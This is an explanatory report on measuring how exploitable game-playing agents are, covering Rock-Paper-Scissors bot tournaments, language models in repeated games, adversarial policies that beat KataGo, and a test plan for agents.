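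In larger games, researchers freeze the agent and train an adversary to beat it. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might win more. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two variations. ISMCTS-BR combines reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves, while MADRID uses no training and searches for situations the agent handles badly.

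The method that takes the least computation is to play the agent against a varied population and record its worst average loss. Lanctot and colleagues checked how much exploitability this misses in repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors. For each of their 43 bots, they trained eight learners against it and compared the best learner's winnings with those of the most successful rival bot. On average, the rival bot won about 75% as much as the learner.

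Luck can also make the worst loss look too high. A uniformly random player has an exploitability of 0, but Lanctot and colleagues recorded worst losses for it of 1.2 points a match in one test and 9.3 in another. A random player's score in a 1,000-throw match has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so its average over 50 matches has a standard deviation of about 3.7. The worst of 43 such averages would typically be a loss of about 8 through luck alone. To avoid this bias, a designer can use one set of matches to find the most damaging opponent and a fresh set to measure the damage.

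### Forty-three bots and a thousand throws

The 43 bots come from programming competitions in the early 2000s. Competitors wrote 25 of them, and the organiser added 18 simpler ones, such as always-rock and the mostly-scissors player. Each match lasts 1,000 throws. Lanctot and colleagues scored a player by its average return against the whole population minus its average loss to the opponent that beat it most heavily.

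| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Population-trained agent (PopRL) | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Language model with 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Uniformly random bot | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Mostly scissors | −212.6 | 399.8 | −612.5 |
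| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000 | −1,610.1 |

Greenberg, which won the second competition, extends Iocaine Powder's method of choosing among many predictors by their past results. Both bots win heavily against weak opponents and lose almost nothing to strong ones. Further down the ranking, the worst loss affects the order. Phasenbott had the fourth-highest return in the table of bots and learners, at 232, but it lost 112 to its most damaging opponent. Its score of 121 put it behind Shofar, which returned only 152 but never lost by more than 17.

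The two measures need not have equal weight, and Lanctot and colleagues note that other weights may suit other purposes. A designer whose agent will mostly face careless opponents could give less weight to the agent's worst loss.

In each training match, PopRL played either a bot from the population or another learning copy of itself. Matches against the bots trained it to exploit weaknesses, and it earned less against the copy if it became exploitable. This resembles a restricted Nash response, which also mixes a modelled opponent with one that is free to choose its strategy. PopRL's network was also trained to identify the opponent it was facing.

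The agent's score overstates how well it would do against unfamiliar bots, because it trained against the bots used in the test. Lanctot and colleagues measured this effect with a simpler learner that had no copy of itself to play against. It returned 220 when it trained on the whole population, but when they held ten bots at a time out of training, it returned only 120 to 130 against those ten. Adding the identification task raised the return against the held-out bots by 11 to 16 points.

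The language model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had not been trained on the game. Given the list of past throws, it predicted the opponent's next one, and a short program played the throw that would beat the predicted one. The model's size mainly affected how well the agent resisted exploitation. The smallest version, with 400 million parameters, returned 110 and lost 323 to its most damaging opponent.

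Even the large model's worst loss of 46 is a poor measure of its true exploitability. The program always acted on the model's most likely prediction, so its throws contained no randomness. An opponent running the same model on the same history could work out every throw in advance and win nearly all 1,000 points. No bot in the population could do this, so the population test did not reveal the weakness.

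The best regret-minimising learner chose among the three throws and six simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last throw or playing what beats it. Lanctot and colleagues tested four learning methods in four settings that used past throws differently. A method that minimises swap regret had the smallest worst loss in all four, which fits the theory that low swap regret protects a learner from steering. Keeping separate records for longer histories hurt more than it helped. Remembering two rounds instead of one raised that method's return from 168 to 174 but increased its worst loss from 48 to 100.

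Standard deep learning methods that trained only against copies of themselves scored about as well as a random player or much worse. One table in the study lists a score of 8.1 for a Q-learning agent with a ten-round memory, but subtracting its worst loss of 8.6 from its return of −0.5 gives −9.1. The agent's results are hard to tell apart from those of random play.

### Prediction accuracy is a separate measurement

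Lanctot and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict each bot's next throw. It was right 100% of the time for always-rock. For the bots that competitors had entered, its accuracy ranged from 48% for Markovbails to 94% for Peterbot. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

They then trained a single network on 30 randomly chosen bots and tested it on the other 13, repeating this with ten different splits. Its accuracy was 69.1% in games between bots from the training set and 55.7% in games between unseen bots. Accuracy fell mainly when the bot being predicted was unfamiliar. It was still 67.4% for a familiar bot playing an unfamiliar partner, but only 57.8% for an unfamiliar bot playing a familiar one. Different programmers' bots therefore share some habits, which a forecaster can learn before it meets a particular opponent.

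How accurately a bot's throws can be predicted doesn't show how much it will lose. Peterbot was easy to predict and lost 928 points to its most damaging rival, but the π bot, whose throws are all fixed in advance, lost only 81.

Markovbails is a more surprising case. Suppose a forecaster is right with probability $a$, always plays what beats its forecast, and ties as often as it loses when it is wrong. It then gains

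$$a - \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{3a-1}{2}$$

per throw. At 48% accuracy this is 0.22, or 220 points a match, but no rival took more than about 18 from Markovbails. One reason is that the network had trained on about a million matches, while a rival has only the 1,000 throws of the current one.

The other reason is that the accuracy is an average over all of a bot's opponents. Against an opponent that always throws rock, a good bot soon throws paper every time, so it becomes just as predictable while winning every point. A high average can therefore be a sign that a bot is exploiting others. Designers should record accuracy separately for each opponent, alongside the points won or lost in the same match.

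### Programs written by a language model

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, used the same 43 bots to test programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025. They adapted policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an older method that builds up a set of strategies. In each step, PSRO finds an equilibrium mixture of the strategies in the set, trains a neural network to beat that mixture, and adds the network to the set. Instead of training a network, they asked Gemini to write a program that would beat the mixture, and repeated this 20 times.

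| Method | Average return | Worst loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shown rivals' code and revising programs that lost | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Gemini, with large-scale evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini, told nothing about rivals | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Gemma 3 language model (27 billion parameters) predicting each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

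The programs written without information about rivals look nearly as good as the best method when judged by return alone, but in their worst loss an opponent took 61% of the available points from them.

The evolutionary search had the smallest worst-case loss but a low return. As the set of strategies improves, weak strategies drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so the search gets little reward for exploiting weak opponents. Training only against strong opponents can therefore produce an agent that is hard to beat but earns little.

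The best single program returned 238, less than either Greenberg or Iocaine Powder. It ran 32 predictors and weighted each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent success, so a predictor twice as successful as another got 32 times the weight. One predictor assumed that the opponent was modelling the program in the way that had worked best against the opponent. Gemini had in effect rebuilt much of the design of the bots that won the competitions more than 20 years earlier. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that its training data may have included descriptions of those bots.

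In matches of 100 hands of Leduc, the programs from the evolutionary search won 110 points from a player who always called, while an equilibrium strategy won 62. Their worst result was a loss of 4.4 points to the equilibrium strategy. But they were tested against only that strategy and two passive players. None of the three adapts to exploit an opponent, so the 4.4-point loss is a weak lower bound on the programs' exploitability.

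### Strong players with large weaknesses

An adversary trained against one agent can find weaknesses that ordinary opponents never expose. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* recounts how Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated robots that had learned zero-sum games by self-play. Their adversaries trained for only 3% as many time steps as the victims. In a game where the adversary had to stop the victim from getting past, it won by falling over and curling into a ball. Most opponents would have walked past it, but the unfamiliar sight made the victim lose its balance.

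Those robots weren't especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, but it lost to amateurs.

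The adversary won mainly by letting KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. It also won some games against other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the same method.

Go is zero-sum, and training by self-play already resembles practice against an adversary. If strong average results guaranteed safety in any setting, they should have done so in Go. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but those games had rarely produced positions of this kind.

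### How the defences have held up

As a defence, Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim robots against the adversary that had beaten them. The retrained victims withstood that adversary, but a newly trained adversary beat them, and they also played worse against normal opponents.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* tested a broader defence, in which an agent trains against many learning opponents at once. In a simple game of laser tag, adversaries needed less than 60% as much training as ordinary self-play agents to beat them. Agents trained against larger populations generally took longer to beat. But training against 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation, and in a second game, using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

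Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and the victim learned to defend against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

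| Defended program | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick. To a person, they looked only slightly different from each other and were no harder to defend against. The exception, which won 91% of games, led KataGo to give away two stones, after which the rules prevented it from recapturing.

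The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Learning to defend against any one known attack also took little computation. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

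Their results also show that a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the latest victim, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. The final adversary later beat those same victims, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

No defence published since then seems to have fixed this vulnerability in Go agents. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited the KataGo attack as evidence that strong multi-agent systems are vulnerable. Its MADRID method finds weaknesses faster but does not fix them.

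### Language models in repeated games

Language models are good at spotting fixed patterns. In the tests by Hennes and colleagues, even the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, took 998 of a possible 1,000 points from always-rock. The mostly-scissors player distinguishes the models better. The highest expected score against it is 400, and the 270-million-parameter model scored 197, the 1-billion model 354, the 4-billion model 395 and the 27-billion model 392. In all these agents, a program turned the model's forecast into a throw, so the results measure only how well the models predict.

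*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people with leading language models, including Google's Gemini models, in 300-round games against 15 bots. Some bots followed a simple rule 90% of the time, and others tracked the player's habits and countered them. The models won more often than people did and could beat more complex bots. Players gained 3 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss, so the game wasn't strictly zero-sum, although uniform play was still an equilibrium.

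Models do less well at keeping their own play unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models at rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that could see the probability of each throw before choosing its own. If a model plays rock 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the adversary plays paper and gains an average of 0.85 per round. Models trained to follow instructions lost more than their base models, which had been trained only to predict text. As a possible reason, the study examined how heavily each model favours a single throw.

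Instruction training may thus make a model both more useful and easier to exploit. Newer models may differ, but the same remedy works with any model: the agent can choose its probabilities and use a random-number generator to draw the action.

A model may also have memorised the textbook answer. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports a tournament among six language models with payoffs altered so that the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. A model that throws each a third of the time against an opponent who always throws rock scores an average of 1/3 of a point less per round than it would with the equilibrium strategy. Testers can therefore use the altered payoffs to tell whether a model has worked out its probabilities or recalled them.

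*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, models outscored classical strategies more often and by larger margins as matches went on. But in this game, a model's own payoff matters more than its margin over an opponent. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent, yet it can earn the full reward for cooperation, while a player who always defects may win every match and earn little.

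There is much less evidence on whether models yield to extreme demands, because an opponent that always plays rock makes no demand, and the best response to one that always defects is to defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) comes closer to testing this, since it includes coordination games against opponents that always choose the same option. When that option favors the opponent over the model, matching it amounts to giving way. But the prompts stated in advance that there would be only ten rounds, which leaves little time for resistance to raise the model's earnings, so a model that gave way might be making a sensible choice.

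According to the paper's title, models from different providers and generations have become more alike in competitive games but still differ in how they cooperate. Designers therefore can't assume that one model will respond to a bully as another did, and should repeat the test whenever they change models.

When a model fails, it may have missed the opponent's pattern or not known how to respond to it. Two studies could help separate these failures. *RevengeBench* (2026) gives GPT-5, DeepSeek v3.2, Grok-4.1-fast and two other models code reconstructed from an opponent's behaviour, and compares their results with those under other conditions. If a model still can't win when the code is good, its problem is with responding. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) pairs DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with five fixed opponents and examines the model's internal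 activity as well as its moves.

### A test plan

The table shows what a good agent can earn per round, on average, in the two games used throughout, once it has identified its opponent. When one player moves first but the other can't see the move, the results should be the same as in simultaneous play. If they differ, either the software is revealing moves or the agent is reacting to the order of play alone, as some people do.

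| Opponent | Simultaneous | Agent first, action seen | Agent first, only mixture seen | Agent second, sees action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rock-Paper-Scissors* | | | | |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% scissors | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Always rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversary trained against the agent | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Chicken* | | | | |
| Always swerves | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Never swerves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
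| Adapts to earn the most | 1 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Tries to hurt the agent at any cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The uniformly random player is a good first fixed opponent because no agent can expect to beat it in simultaneous play. Over 100 matches of 1,000 throws, luck rarely moves the average match score by more than about 5 points, so a larger profit suggests that the agent is seeing throws it shouldn't. The next fixed opponents to test are the mostly-scissors player and a player who rotates through the three throws. An agent that beats one but not the other probably has too narrow a class of opponent models. If the agent is a language model, the actions should have neutral names, which *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used to keep models from favouring familiar words.

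Some opponents should change strategy partway through the test. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) used players who throw rock in their first two encounters and scissors from then on. An agent that relies only on those first two encounters keeps throwing paper and loses. The test should record how many rounds the agent takes to recover.

A test in Chicken should include at least two drivers who look the same to an agent that always swerves: one who never swerves, and one who swerves after the agent has gone straight three times in a row. An agent that averages 1 against both is giving in too early, before the second driver would swerve. An agent that averages 0 against the driver who never swerves is never giving way. When the agent moves first and the other driver adapts, an average near 1 means that the agent is swerving when it could commit to going straight.

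**Adaptive opponents.** *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a bot that counts how often a player repeats its last throw, moves to the throw that beats it, or moves to the throw that loses to it. The bot predicts the most frequent of these and plays the counter. A player with any fixed habit therefore wins for a while at most, then loses round after round. An agent can win most rounds by keeping the same counts and changing its habit whenever the bot catches up. Tests in general-sum games should also include an opponent that steers learners and a check of the agent's log for swap regret.

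**Adversarial opponents.** The tester freezes the agent's code and parameters but lets it learn within each match, as it would in use, and trains adversaries against it over whole matches. Outside zero-sum games, this takes two kinds of adversary, one rewarded for its own payoff and one for the agent's losses. If only the second kind hurts the agent, the agent is vulnerable but not exploitable. For example, an agent that never swerves in a game of Chicken is hurt only by an opponent willing to crash.

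Testers should train each kind of adversary from several starting points and with more than one method, since a single adversary may get stuck, and report how much computation each one used. After any repair to the agent, they should train new adversaries from scratch, because testing against the old ones can show only that the agent has learned to handle an attack it has already seen.

The test should pair the agent with copies of itself and with other designers' agents, and record both players' payoffs. If the copies crash into each other, the agent can't coordinate with copies of itself. If a partner earns less than its security level, the agent is probably extorting it. The test should include some opponents the agent never met in training, because results against familiar opponents can be nearly twice as good as results against new ones.
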